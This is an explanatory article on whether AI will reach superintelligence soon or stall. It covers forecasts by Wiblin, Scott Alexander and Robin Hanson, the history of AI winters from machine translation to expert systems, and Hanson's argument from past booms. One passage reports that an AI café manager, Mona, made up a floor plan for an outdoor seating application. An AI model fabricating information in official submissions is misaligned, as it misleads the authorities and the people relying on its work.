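# Will AI reach superintelligence within decades or stall? Forecasts, past AI winters and Robin Hanson's case for a long wait

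## What would count as superintelligence, and what would count as a stall?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Nobody has built it, and forecasters disagree by more than a century about when it will arrive. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a July 2026 episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, host Rob Wiblin says estimates in the AI industry range from 2028 to perhaps 25 years away. The economist Robin Hanson expects a much later date. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, he put his median at roughly 2150 for AI that merely equals people. In 1983, after reading about some dramatic AI demonstrations, Hanson had decided that machines would soon overtake human thinking, quit graduate school in physics and spent nine years doing AI research.

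This gap exists partly because people read the evidence differently and partly because two forecasters may use the same term for different events.

### Human-level AI and superintelligence

Human-level AI is AI that can do nearly all human cognitive work about as well and as cheaply as people. Many writers call it artificial general intelligence (AGI), and some surveys call it high-level machine intelligence, though definitions vary. Price matters as much as ability. Hanson expects an economic upheaval once human-level AI is "as cheap to rent as human workers". A machine that matched an accountant but cost ten times an accountant's salary would be a major scientific achievement, but it would change very few offices.

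Suppose an AI system can prove theorems that mathematicians have failed to prove but cannot run a small office. People who define human-level AI by the hardest intellectual problems a machine can solve will say it has arrived, while those who define it by the jobs a machine can do will say it hasn't and may think it is a long way off.

The example is close to the real situation. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a widely believed conjecture about the unit distance problem, a famous puzzle in geometry. Meanwhile Andon Labs had put an AI manager called Mona in charge of a café in Stockholm. According to Wiblin, Mona hired two baristas and arranged the electricity, but it also made up a floor plan for its outdoor seating application, sometimes missed the deadline for ordering food, and bought 120 eggs for a café that had no way to cook them. The bank balance fell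 from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported in November that the café logged fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many of those days the fees for running the model matched or exceeded the takings.

A failing café proves little by itself, since most cafés that humans open fail too. Office work is a fairer test. The research group Epoch AI gave models tasks from its own working week, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded them as it would grade a colleague. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported an average score of 65% for the leading models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the six models in a later round met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. One of the six, Anthropic's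 Claude Fable 5.2, had solved two open problems in theoretical physics, according to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The same article quotes the business professor Ethan Mollick calling the model "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI".

The choice of definition can move a forecast by decades. In *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and thinks it as likely as not by 2034. His middle guess is that it will take another ten years, until the mid-2040s, for AI to actually do even half of those jobs. Hanson sets a harder test. In a 2024 debate with the podcaster Liron Shapira, excerpted in *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis*, he said that the measure he cares about is the share of jobs that machines do more cost-effectively than humans, and that it was "not at all crazy" to expect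 people to still be better at some jobs in 2100. One person could accept all of these dates without contradiction, because each is for a different event.

Superintelligence has the same problem. Alexander considers two versions. One is AI obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields, though a different system may lead in each field. The other, which he names after the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is an AI that could produce a century's worth of technology in a year if given its own laboratories and factories. He gives a 75% chance that the genius version arrives within ten years of AGI, and the same chance that the Bostrom version arrives within fifty. He allows more time for the Bostrom version partly because new technology normally requires many people to tinker with the previous generation, and it isn't obvious that any amount of intelligence would remove that step.

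### Winters, stalls and slow adoption

People who say that AI will "slow down" may mean any of three things. An AI winter is a period of several years in which funding for AI and interest in it fall sharply after a boom. A stall is a period of decades in which AI gets little closer to human-level ability, whatever happens to funding. Slow adoption means that capable systems exist but spread slowly through the economy. These can happen together, and one can cause another, but each can also happen without the others.

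AI funding could fall while capability keeps rising. Progress depends heavily on training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, and Wiblin notes that the price of a given amount of computing fell by around 30% a year over the past decade. At that rate the price halves in about two years, so a laboratory that lost half its budget could afford its old quantity of computing again two years later. Its progress would have fallen well behind the present trend, which depends on spending more every year, but would not have stopped. Prices have recently risen, however, with the rent on a 2022 Nvidia chip up by half between December 2025 and July 2026 because demand for AI outran the supply of chips. A collapse in funding would presumably remove much of that demand.

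Opinion about AI can diverge from its capabilities even more easily than investment can. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) "slop" and thought they needed another decade of work. The public had dismissed OpenAI's GPT-5 as a flop. Yet the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on about 40 benchmarks into one number, was rising at least as fast as ever. Two months later Karpathy tried newer coding agents and changed his mind. Investors did not pull out during this time, so it was not an AI winter.

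AI capability could stop improving while money keeps flowing. Customers would still pay for the existing models, and firms would go on finding uses for them. Wiblin puts Anthropic's revenue in May 2026 at an annual rate of $47 billion, and estimates that the company charges more than twice what it costs to answer a prompt. But the industry, betting on further growth, is spending perhaps $600 billion on data centres and equipment in 2026, and needs roughly that much revenue a year to earn a good return. A halt in progress could therefore set off an AI winter, though the existing models might be useful enough to earn back the investment.

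Slow adoption alongside rapid technical progress is the easiest combination to picture. Alexander estimates that the personal computer took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most jobs, and that regulation has delayed Waymo's driverless taxis by about five years. The essay *What will be left for us to work on?* makes this gap central to the "AI as normal technology" position. On that view, AI is transformative on the scale of the industrial revolution, but its effects arrive through a chain of economic and social adjustments unless something like AI improving itself breaks the pattern. Alexander agrees that adoption is hard, but his middle estimates are four years for the step from AGI to genius-level AI and ten for adoption, so in most of the futures he imagines, superhuman systems exist before ordinary human-level ones have finished spreading.

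A missing capability and slow adoption can look the same from outside. If few offices have handed work to AI, they may be slow to adopt it, or they may have tried it and found that it didn't do the work well enough. Hong and colleagues suspect that benchmarks hide some of these shortcomings, because test designers favour tasks that are easy to grade and developers sometimes train their models to do well on the tests.

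This also makes a stall hard to recognise. If a capabilities index stayed flat for many years, that would be a strong sign of a stall, but the index could also keep rising while AI got no closer to doing whole jobs. Wiblin regrets that no existing test shows whether AI is improving faster on clean, checkable tasks or on messy ones. The little evidence there is on messy tasks suggests improvement. In Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine, the models of mid-2025 finished with about $1,000 and those of mid-2026 with around $10,000. That is still far below the $60,000 that the designers think a good human player could pass, but a tenfold gain in a year is evidence against a stall.

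### Inside views, outside views and medians

Forecasters reach their dates in two broad ways. An inside view is based on the details and mechanisms of the case at hand, while an outside view sets most of those details aside and is based on how similar cases turned out. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* gives the standard example of a project that you expect to finish in a month after looking at its steps, but that would take a year judging by similar projects.

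Alexander's case for 2034 relies mostly on the inside view. He lists what current systems lack, such as reliability and awareness of their situation, and judges how fast each gap is closing. Hanson relies on the outside view. He says that every decade since 1950 has produced demonstrations as striking as the ones that drew him to Silicon Valley, and that none led to human-level AI.

*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* objects that the project example doesn't show that extrapolating from the past is reliable in general. Correcting planners' forecasts makes sense because planners are known to be overoptimistic. Hanson has a partial answer, since he claims that we have a bias about AI too, underestimating how much a machine would have to match because our minds feel simple to us. The question is then whether that bias still misleads people who have years of measurements and not just a few impressive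 demonstrations. Karpathy's case is mixed evidence, because an expert's inside view proved unreliable within two months, but he had been too pessimistic.

Many forecasters blend the two views, and the blend explains a feature of their numbers that often confuses readers. A median forecast is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. It leaves open how the probability is spread on either side. A median of 2060 is compatible with a 15% chance by 2032, as a made-up forecaster can show. She gives one chance in four to an inside view on which current methods are nearly enough. If that view is right, she expects human-level AI by 2032 with 60% probability and by 2060 for certain. She gives the other three chances in four to an outside view, on which it has no chance of arriving by 2032 and a one-in-three chance by 2060. Then:

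- Chance by 2032: 0.25 × 0.60 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.15
- Chance by 2060: 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × ⅓ = 0.50

"Around 2060" is a fair summary of her view but a poor basis for planning, because she also thinks there is about a one-in-seven chance of human-level AI within six years. Alexander's actual forecast is similarly lopsided. He gives a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045, with the remaining 25% spread indefinitely over later years.

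Hanson describes the uncertainty around his median date of 2150 as wide, but he is also "pretty sure" human-level AI won't come within thirty years. That confidence needs a separate argument, because someone could share his median and still see a serious chance of human-level AI in the 2030s.

### Why the date matters

Hanson expects the arrival to be abrupt, whenever it comes. He thinks the world economy, which now doubles about every fifteen years, could double every few months once factories run by AI can make more AI. Anyone choosing a career or writing a law would want to know whether that is five years away or 120.

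The date also bears on the argument that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates and takes that danger very seriously, presents eleven objections to the argument as stops on what he calls the Doom Train. Each objection, if true, would be a reason to reject the argument's conclusion. The first is that AGI isn't coming soon. Others are that AI cannot go far beyond human intelligence, that intelligence brings moral goodness, that developers will keep the process safe, and that researchers can align a superintelligence, meaning get it to act as its makers intend.

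In Shapira's 2025 episode *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, the mathematics student Liam Robins gave the first stop a 15% chance. Shapira called that very reasonable and described it as "maybe there'll be another winter or something". But putting human-level AI out of reach for a generation would take a stall, since a winter of several years would hardly be enough.

The first stop also differs from most of the others in that it delays the danger rather than removing it. If intelligence really does bring moral goodness, the danger goes away, but if human-level AI is eighty years off, people will still have to make the system safe when it comes. Delay improves the odds at other stops, since it gives researchers more time to solve alignment and governments more time to set rules. That is one reason to heed Shapira's own warning against treating the stops as independent and multiplying their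 probabilities.

How much the time helps depends on how people use it. Alexander guesses that a really good alignment team with plenty of computing power and years to work would lower the probability of catastrophe by 20 percentage points compared with a mediocre team in a rush. That difference reflects the team's quality and computing power as well as time. Hanson doubts that the early years of a long wait would help safety research much. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he argues that useful work on future problems usually starts from concrete designs, and that AI is still too far away for it to be worth building up a field of safety research.

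The kind of delay matters too. Slow adoption gives workers and regulators time to adjust, but it offers little protection against a dangerous system inside the laboratory that built it. An AI winter could shrink budgets for safety research along with the rest of AI funding. A stall would give the most time, but if it ended only when someone found a quite different way to build AI, much of the safety work done in the meantime might not apply to the new systems.

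## Why did earlier AI booms end in winters?

Hanson's list of scares about automation goes back to the 1820s, but artificial intelligence got its name only in 1955, in a funding proposal for a summer workshop. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) wanted ten people to spend two months working out how machines could use language, form abstractions and improve themselves. They expected "a significant advance" on at least one of these problems by the end of the summer. They conceded that computers might be too slow and have too little memory to simulate the higher functions of the brain, but they thought the main obstacle was that nobody could write programs that made full use of existing machines.

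AI went through two booms before 2012, and each ended in funding cuts. Both times, methods that had worked on small, carefully chosen problems failed on ordinary ones or cost too much. Politics and the falling price of computers also contributed to the cuts.

### Early promises and machine translation

Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted in 1960 that machines would be technically capable of replacing people in every function of an organisation in "much less than 25 years". The historian Thomas Haigh quotes this forecast in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM. In 1965 Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within twenty years. Both deadlines had passed by about 1985.

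Researchers had a financial reason to talk this way. The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), part of the US defence department, reportedly spent more on AI in the 1960s than the rest of the world put together. Most of ARPA's money went to MIT and Stanford, without competitive review or a list of promised results. AI had almost no commercial products that might attract other backers, so, as Haigh points out, the field depended on persuading a few rich sponsors that spectacular success was close.

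Machine translation lost its sponsors first. In January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a computer translating Russian sentences about crude oil and TNT into readable English. The organisers had picked the 49 sentences, and the machine had a vocabulary of 250 words. Over the next decade, US agencies spent about $20 million on machine translation and related work, then asked a committee of scientists and linguists what to do next.

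*Language and Machines* (1966), a report by the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), printed the 1954 sentences beside passages that four newer systems had produced from an ordinary article on space biology. The 1954 output was easier to read. One of the newer systems could not determine which meaning of a Russian word applied, so it put "onion/bow" in a list of seeds. Another translated the Russian for "guinea pigs" as "maritime piglets". To choose between "onion" and "bow", a translator has to know what the sentence is about. Victor Yngve, who worked on machine translation at MIT, concluded that it would be adequate only when the machine could understand the text, and that this would be very hard to achieve.

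Machine translation was also uneconomical. Readers of raw machine translations in physics were 21% slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. Human editing improved the text but brought the Air Force's cost to $36 per thousand Russian words, when contract translators charged $33. Even a better machine would have saved little. ALPAC estimated the government's entire translation bill at about $13 million a year, and translators were plentiful. One government service had 4,000 under contract but used only about 300 in an average month.

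The committee wanted research on computers and language to continue. Its chairman, John Pierce, recommended $2.5 million to $3 million a year for it, partly because officials feared that the report, read alone, would end all support. Funding for machine translation still dried up. In *Science*, Nelson (1967) counted only a few American institutions with projects in the field.

### Combinatorial explosion

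Much of the AI of the 1960s worked by search. A program listed the actions open to it, then the actions that each of those would make possible, and so on until some sequence reached the goal. This works well on short problems. Suppose there are ten possible actions at every step, and a computer can check a million sequences a second, which would have been very fast at the time:

| Steps to the goal | Sequences to check | Time needed |
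|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 million | 1 second |
| 10 | 10 billion | about 3 hours |
| 15 | 1,000 trillion | about 32 years |
| 20 | 100 million trillion | about 3 million years |

A faster computer hardly helps. If each extra step in a problem multiplies the work by ten, a machine a thousand times as fast gets only three steps further in the same time. If computing speed doubles every two years, those three steps take twenty years of hardware progress. Researchers call this growth the combinatorial explosion. Lighthill (1973), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey for Britain's main science funding body, singled out the failure to recognise its implications as a general cause of the field's disappointments.

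One way round it was to limit a program to a very small, simple world. At MIT, Terry Winograd wrote SHRDLU, which answered typed questions about coloured blocks on an imaginary table and followed typed instructions to move them. It could work out whether any object was bigger than all the pyramids yet narrower than whatever it stood on, but only because the table held so little. For decades textbooks reprinted a long dialogue between Winograd and the program. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, Haigh reports that Winograd later called the dialogue carefully scripted and said the program had never worked reliably, even on its blocks.

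The other way was to give the program knowledge. If rules of thumb, called heuristics, eliminate eight of the ten actions at every step, a twenty-step problem has only about a million sequences left, and the search takes one second instead of three million years. Lighthill agreed that heuristics worked. His best example was DENDRAL, a program that inferred the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements, using detailed knowledge of chemistry that its makers had put in. But he considered the need for people to supply this knowledge a serious setback for the bolder hopes about AI.

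Neural networks offered a possible way around this problem because they learn from examples. Frank Rosenblatt's Mark I Perceptron, built in the late 1950s, took in an image from a 400-pixel camera and passed it through 512 weights, which training adjusted until the outputs fitted the examples. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's 1969 book *Perceptrons* showed how little a network with a single layer of weights could recognise.

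For example, no choice of weights makes a single unit switch on when exactly one of its two inputs is 1 and stay off otherwise. Suppose each input is either 0 or 1, the weights are *a* and *b*, and the unit switches on when the weighted sum exceeds a threshold *t*. It must switch on when either input alone is 1, so *a* and *b* must each exceed *t*. It must stay off when both inputs are 0, so *t* cannot be negative. It must also stay off when both are 1, so *a* + *b* cannot exceed *t*. But if *a* and *b* are each greater than a non-negative *t*, their sum is also greater than *t*.

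Extra layers remove this limit, but researchers then had no good way to train them. By the 1980s neural networks had disappeared from the main AI textbooks, which left hand-written knowledge as the leading answer to the combinatorial explosion.

### The cuts of the 1970s

Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician with no background in AI, for his view of the field, and he spent two months reading and talking to researchers. He approved of work on industrial automation and on computer models of the brain, but criticized the research on general-purpose robots that claimed to join the two. He also noted that scientists were still writing to him in 1972 about machines exceeding human intelligence by 2000. He suggested comparing such forecasts with the record of earlier ones.

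John McCarthy, a founder of the field, complained in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill referred to many authors but no specific papers. In *Lessons from the Lighthill Flap* (McCarthy, 1990), he still called Lighthill's division of the subject "eccentric". There are also doubts about the survey's independence. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found that the council had steered it from the start, and Haigh writes that the council commissioned it to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh. According to Bushell (2025), in *Brain boxes*, that laboratory was already quarrelling over administration and access to computers, and its requests for expensive American hardware worried the council.

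Bushell writes that British funding for basic AI research dried up quickly after the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). An overview attached to an online copy of the report describes a loss of confidence that lasted almost a decade, until a government programme, Alvey, revived large-scale work in the early 1980s.

American cuts began for a different reason. In 1973 Congress, worried during the Vietnam era about military power over universities, barred ARPA (now DARPA) from funding research without a direct military use. Disappointment with AI deepened the cuts. The roboticist Hans Moravec later recalled talk at DARPA of teaching some researchers a lesson by cutting contracts worth $2 million a year to almost nothing. He thought researchers had trapped themselves by failing to deliver what they had promised and then having to promise at least as much in the next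 proposal.

But Haigh disputes that this amounted to a winter. Membership of the Association for Computing Machinery's special interest group on AI, the main American association for AI researchers, rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978, and books mentioned AI more and more often. Membership is a crude measure, since joining a society costs far less than running a laboratory, but its growth is hard to reconcile with a general collapse of interest. Britain had a winter in the 1970s, and so did machine translation. In the United States, the cuts fell hardest on a few famous laboratories, whose members later wrote much of the field's history, while AI as a whole kept growing.

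### Expert systems and the crash of the late 1980s

The second boom grew out of DENDRAL. Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford computer scientist behind it, argued that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match the decisions of a highly skilled professional. To build one of these "expert systems", a "knowledge engineer" interviewed an expert, turned the answers into "if this, then that" rules, and ran them on test cases. When the program made a mistake, the engineer traced the rules that led to it and asked the expert what to change.

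The best-known commercial example was XCON, which the computer maker DEC used to work out which parts belonged in each customer's order. It began with 480 rules. DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. By 1985 companies around the world were spending over $1 billion a year on AI, mostly on their own AI departments. One entrepreneur remembered about one new expert-system firm appearing each week.

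Governments also invested in AI. Japan began its Fifth Generation project, which included work on computers that people could address in ordinary language. Feigenbaum campaigned to convince Americans that Japan would overtake them unless they invested heavily in expert systems. The British government put £350 million into the Alvey programme. DARPA spent $1 billion on its Strategic Computing Initiative between 1983 and 1993, and one of the goals was a self-driving military vehicle. DARPA assumed that existing methods for vision, language and expert reasoning would be ready for large-scale use once hardware improved. Hanson left physics for AI in 1983, when this wave of investment was starting.

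Some insiders expected trouble. At a 1984 conference panel, published as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case that he said some people were calling the "AI Winter". The military vehicles would fail, the Japanese project would go nowhere, the start-ups would collapse and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects. He thought this unlikely, but his Yale colleague Roger Schank was more pessimistic. Large companies were staffing AI groups with people who had little training in the subject, and Schank expected their executives to complain to the government when the results disappointed. He also admitted that ten years earlier he had promised to solve certain problems within a decade, and said that even fifty years might not be enough. DARPA's representative on the panel thought government funding would probably continue.

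Most of McDermott's worst case came true within a few years. DARPA abandoned its autonomous vehicle at the end of 1987 and later redirected its computing research towards fast numerical machines. The Fifth Generation project ended in the early 1990s short of its original goals. The market for Lisp machines, expensive computers designed to run the main AI programming language, collapsed in 1987, wiping out an industry worth about half a billion dollars. That collapse is weak evidence about AI, because it happened when general-purpose workstations became fast enough to run the same programs for less money.

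A deeper problem with expert systems was that hand-written rules are brittle. They cover the situations the expert and the engineer thought of, and can fail absurdly in others. For example, a rule might add a controller to any disk drive order that doesn't include one. A clerk who sees that the customer wants the drive as a spare will leave the order alone, but the program will add the controller unless somebody has written a rule about spares. It may then need another rule for a customer who orders a spare drive and a new computer together.

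Such exceptions also make the rules expensive to maintain, because a new rule can conflict with old ones. A set of 480 rules contains 114,960 pairs, and doubling the number of rules roughly quadruples the number of pairs. Most pairs never interact, but an engineer has to find the ones that do. The programs could not learn, so engineers had to update the rules by hand for every new product or procedure. By 1989 DEC employed 59 technical staff to maintain its internal expert systems.

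DEC could afford that, since even at $200,000 each, 59 people would cost less than $12 million a year, well below the savings it reported. Most customers had no single task so valuable, and a shortage of AI specialists had pushed up wages. They had bought the software to replace scarce experts, but needed to hire scarce AI specialists to run it. Hype and venture money don't make a crash inevitable if the product pays for itself. Haigh contrasts this software with relational databases, which also began as bold academic ideas, won Turing Awards (computing's highest prize) and reached the market through start-ups with university connections. Companies found databases useful, and Oracle became one of the world's most successful businesses.

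The most ambitious attempt to fix brittleness was Doug Lenat's Cyc project, which set out to give programs much more knowledge by encoding everyday common sense. Lenat estimated that encoding an encyclopedia's worth would take about 2,000 person-years. He hoped the program would then know enough to learn the rest by reading. Cyc has since grown to 30 million rules without fulfilling that hope.

This second winter was long. Haigh finds in *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM) that combined attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, bottomed out around 1999 and fully recovered only in the early 2010s. Grants became harder to get, and companies stopped expecting the AI label to win them money. But universities kept teaching AI, and Haigh has found no sign that established AI professors left in large numbers. The slump also wasn't worldwide, since South Korean funding and publications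 rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

### What researchers did during the winter

Some of the most important AI work of these years was done under other names. In the 1970s a group at IBM led by Fred Jelinek began to work on speech recognition by estimating from large amounts of text how likely each word was to follow another, instead of trying to write down the rules of English. If a sound could be either "flower" or "flour", the word "plain" just before it makes "flour" the better guess. The group's largest source of text was 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had transcribed while defending itself against an antitrust case.

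By 1984 IBM's system could reliably transcribe speech from a vocabulary of 5,000 words, although a mainframe took all night to process one sentence. IBM applied similar statistical methods to translation in the late 1980s, with great success. By the end of the 1990s, ordinary personal computers could take dictation. Lighthill had called the large sums spent on recognising ordinary speech "wholly wasted". He was right about the methods of his day, but a different method and much cheaper computing solved a good part of the problem within three decades. IBM did not consider Jelinek's work AI, so a history that covered only work labelled AI would omit it.

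Older AI programs mostly treated statements as true or false. Judea Pearl's Bayesian networks, which he set out in a 1988 book, instead link beliefs to evidence and adjust the probability of each belief as new evidence comes in. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, says that leading researchers from rival camps adopted the probabilistic approach within a few years. The loss of faith in expert systems probably helped by making researchers more open to other ideas.

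Neural networks came back too. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams publicised backpropagation, a way to train networks with several layers. After the network processes an example, the program measures the error in the output. It then works backwards through the layers, calculating how a small change in each weight would alter the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. Over many examples, the middle layers can learn useful features that nobody has specified.

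Bell Labs used backpropagation to read handwritten digits, and in 1996 the technology went into commercial cheque-processing machines. Lighthill had written in 1972 that recognising handwriting appeared "completely out of reach". Ten digits are much easier to recognise than free handwriting, however, and neural networks remained a minority interest until the 2010s. Backpropagation needed more examples and computing power than most researchers had.

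### Data and graphics processors

The examples came from the internet. In 2009 a group led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li released ImageNet, a collection that grew to millions of photographs, which online workers had sorted into categories. The computing power came from graphics processors, which chipmakers had developed for video games. These chips draw moving scenes by doing the same simple arithmetic on huge numbers of points at once, and training a neural network consists largely of the same kind of arithmetic.

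In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, at the University of Toronto, trained a large neural network on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. Training took five to six days on two graphics cards made for gamers. In that year's ImageNet contest, programs had five guesses at the category of each photograph. All five of the Toronto network's guesses were wrong for 15.3% of the photographs, compared with 26.2% for the best rival. Computer-vision researchers soon switched to neural networks, and the present boom began.

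The Toronto network had the same general design as the Bell Labs digit reader, with some important refinements, and learned by backpropagation. Data and computing power had changed most since the 1980s, although the Dartmouth group had expected programs to be the bottleneck. It is therefore hard to say how long the second winter delayed progress. More grants in the 1990s would have paid for more experiments, and perhaps for an earlier ImageNet, but could not easily have bought the processing power of 2012.

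## How does Robin Hanson argue from past booms to a long wait?

The boom in expert systems drew Hanson into AI, and he has argued from its failure ever since. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Robin Hanson on Predicting the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he recalls browsing journals in the University of Chicago's physics library in 1982 or 1983 and finding articles on Eurisko, a program by Doug Lenat, who later started Cyc. Journalists were predicting that AI would soon transform the economy. Hanson, who calls his younger self "naive even, and impressionable", roughly believed them. In 1984 he left for Silicon Valley with master's degrees in physics and the philosophy of science.

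As a young man, Hanson pursued both AI and hypertext publishing, a system of linked documents that he knew from the writings of Ted Nelson. He was early but right about hypertext, which took off about ten years later as the World Wide Web. He was badly wrong about AI, and when he looked into its history, he found that many people before him had made the same mistake.

### The argument

Hanson sees a burst of excitement and worry about automation roughly every thirty years. He lists the 1930s, the 1960s, the 1980s to 1990s and the 2010s, sometimes adding the 1910s. There was a forerunner in the 1820s, when many people feared that the new industrial machines would take every job. His argument from this history runs as follows:

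1. Each boom rested on impressive demonstrations of what new machines could do.
2. In each boom, many people forecast that machines would soon replace human workers.
3. Each of those forecasts failed.
4. The present boom rests on the same kind of evidence.
5. We should therefore expect the present forecasts to fail too.

Hanson's argument doesn't depend on how neural networks work, and he leaves such details out because he thinks they can mislead people judging the debate. In a debate about whether a conspiracy was behind the attacks of 11 September 2001, the believer will usually know far more of the details than the sceptic, because the subject is central to the believer's life. Anyone who judges the debate by command of detail will side with the believer. Hanson thinks debates about AI have a similar imbalance. An outsider who cannot settle the technical questions can still check whether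 earlier enthusiasts made the same forecast and how it turned out.

If earlier groups made the same prediction five times and were wrong, Hanson says, the chance that the present group is right is maybe "no more than one in five". In the same interview, he puts the chance that UFOs are alien craft at about one in a thousand and says fast AI progress is more likely than that, though he isn't sure how much more. He accepts that a one-in-five chance would deserve attention.

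In *How To Survive a Robot Uprising*, Hanson (2015) used the argument against Martin Ford, a software engineer whose book *Rise of the Robots* warned that most adults would soon be unable to find work. Ford knew that eminent academics had issued similar warnings in the 1960s, but gave four reasons why this time was different. One was a 2013 estimate by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, "perhaps over the next decade or two". Hanson objected that the figure came mainly from their own labelling of 70 kinds of job as automatable or not, with almost no explanation. Ford also cited worrying trends in wages and employment, which economists could explain in other ways, and the falling price of computers. He gave most space to demonstrations such as Google's driverless cars and Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show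 *Jeopardy!*. Hanson replied that several generations had seen demonstrations that were just as big an advance on earlier systems.

The falling price of computers is harder to dismiss because it has been dramatic. In a blog post quoted in *We Remain A Very Long Way From Being Able To Automate All Jobs*, Hanson points out that most earlier booms also had cheaper hardware, better algorithms and more data. He suggests these had so little effect on employment because jobs differ enormously in how good a machine must be to do them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that jobs are spread evenly over twenty steps of difficulty, each needing a machine ten times as good as the one before. If machines become ten times as good every seven years, they take over another 5% of jobs each time, so even this rapid improvement takes 140 years to automate every job.

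This mechanism would explain why past booms fell short, so Hanson's case rests on more than a count of failures. The argument is weaker if many of the remaining jobs sit close together on the scale, because machines would then reach them all at about the same time. Hanson answers that computer prices had fallen for 70 years while the rate of job displacement held fairly steady, so there is no particular reason to expect a cluster just ahead. But a steady rate shows only that the jobs machines have already reached were spread out. If most office jobs require much the same general ability to read, write and plan, machines could take over many of them at about the same time.

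### His dates and his bets

Past booms alone are not enough to estimate a year for human-level AI, and Hanson's estimates have varied a good deal. In 2015 he expected it to take even longer than two to four centuries, based on what AI researchers had told him about progress in their own specialities. When AI Impacts interviewed him in 2019, he said at least a century and perhaps several. He has also given a median of about 2150 and said he is "pretty sure" it won't happen within thirty years. Those statements probably date from 2022 or early 2023, since he mentions the text generator GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E as the demonstrations then in the news.

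The median date of 2150 implies a much shorter wait than several centuries, probably because the longer figures extrapolate the progress of ordinary software, while the median has to cover every route to human-level AI. One of those routes is brain emulation, a computer model of a particular human brain that is detailed enough to think as that person does. Hanson guessed that emulations were a bit more likely than language models to reach human level first.

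Hanson has offered to bet on the thirty-year claim and has bet on related ones. By 2015 he had staked $1,200, giving odds of 12 to 1, that workers' share of US income would not fall below 40% by 2025. Those odds make sense only if he thought his chance of losing was below one in thirteen. Workers' share stayed well above 40%. He had also staked $1,000, at 20 to 1, that computers and electronic hardware would not exceed 5% of the US economy by 2025.

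Hanson lost a third bet, in which he wagered with his colleague Alex Tabarrok that the GPT line of language models would bring in less than a billion dollars from customers. Metaculus's *Will Robin Hanson win a bet…* (2020), a forecasting question opened in August 2020 with the end of 2024 as the deadline, records the loss. In his Future of Life Institute interview, Hanson noted that Metaculus forecasters rated his chances at about even. He said that customer payments were the most direct test of whether the new systems were about to change the economy. He thought that if people could not even agree that the models would earn a billion dollars, nobody could be describing a revolution.

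A billion dollars was not an especially high bar, since companies' yearly spending on AI had passed it by 1985, before a crash. The present boom differs in how far revenue has exceeded that bar, with Anthropic alone now taking in dozens of times as much a year. Together, the bets suggest that Hanson underestimated how fast AI would find customers but was right that it would not transform workers' share of national income by 2025.

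Hanson has shown little sign of changing his basic view. Early in 2023, with ChatGPT in the headlines, he repeated that such bursts of anxiety had come about every three decades and that the people forecasting an explosion had always been wrong. In 2026 he argued in *This Time Is Always Different* that AI still belongs with the other big changes in history, because most of those were also unprecedented in some way. That piece was about whether to pause AI, and when a reader suggested that he had changed his mind about the dates, he answered that he had said nothing about timescales. He now writes mostly about other things. Of the dozen posts on his blog, *Overcoming Bias*, between mid-September and late October 2026, only one had AI in its title, and it urged readers not to treat AIs as outsiders.

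Hanson has a second reason to expect a long wait, unrelated to past booms. In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?* he argues that the pace of innovation depends on the number of people, that world population may peak in about thirty years, and that innovation could then stop for centuries. Cheap human-level AI would prevent this if it came before the decline went too far. If Hanson is right about population, human-level AI may tend to arrive either fairly soon or very late, rather than at a date from a smooth spread around 2150.

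### Which booms belong in the count?

Hanson's list of booms changes between accounts. In 2015 he mentioned waves in the 1960s and the 1980s. In 2019 he named the 1930s, the 1960s and 1970s, and the 1990s. In 2022 he first listed the 1910s, the 1930s and the early 1960s, then moved the last to the late 1960s. In his 2150 forecast, striking demonstrations appear every decade from 1950. The gaps between booms are not very regular either. About ninety years separate the 1820s from the 1910s, but only twenty separate the 1910s from the 1930s.

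The 1990s are the oddest entry, since AI was in its second winter then. Hanson seems to have the dot-com boom in mind. He describes it as a time when investors expected new technology, including AI, to raise economic growth, and notes that IBM's computer won its famous chess match in 1997. But investors were buying shares in internet companies, so when the price of those shares collapsed, they learned very little about how hard it is to build a thinking machine.

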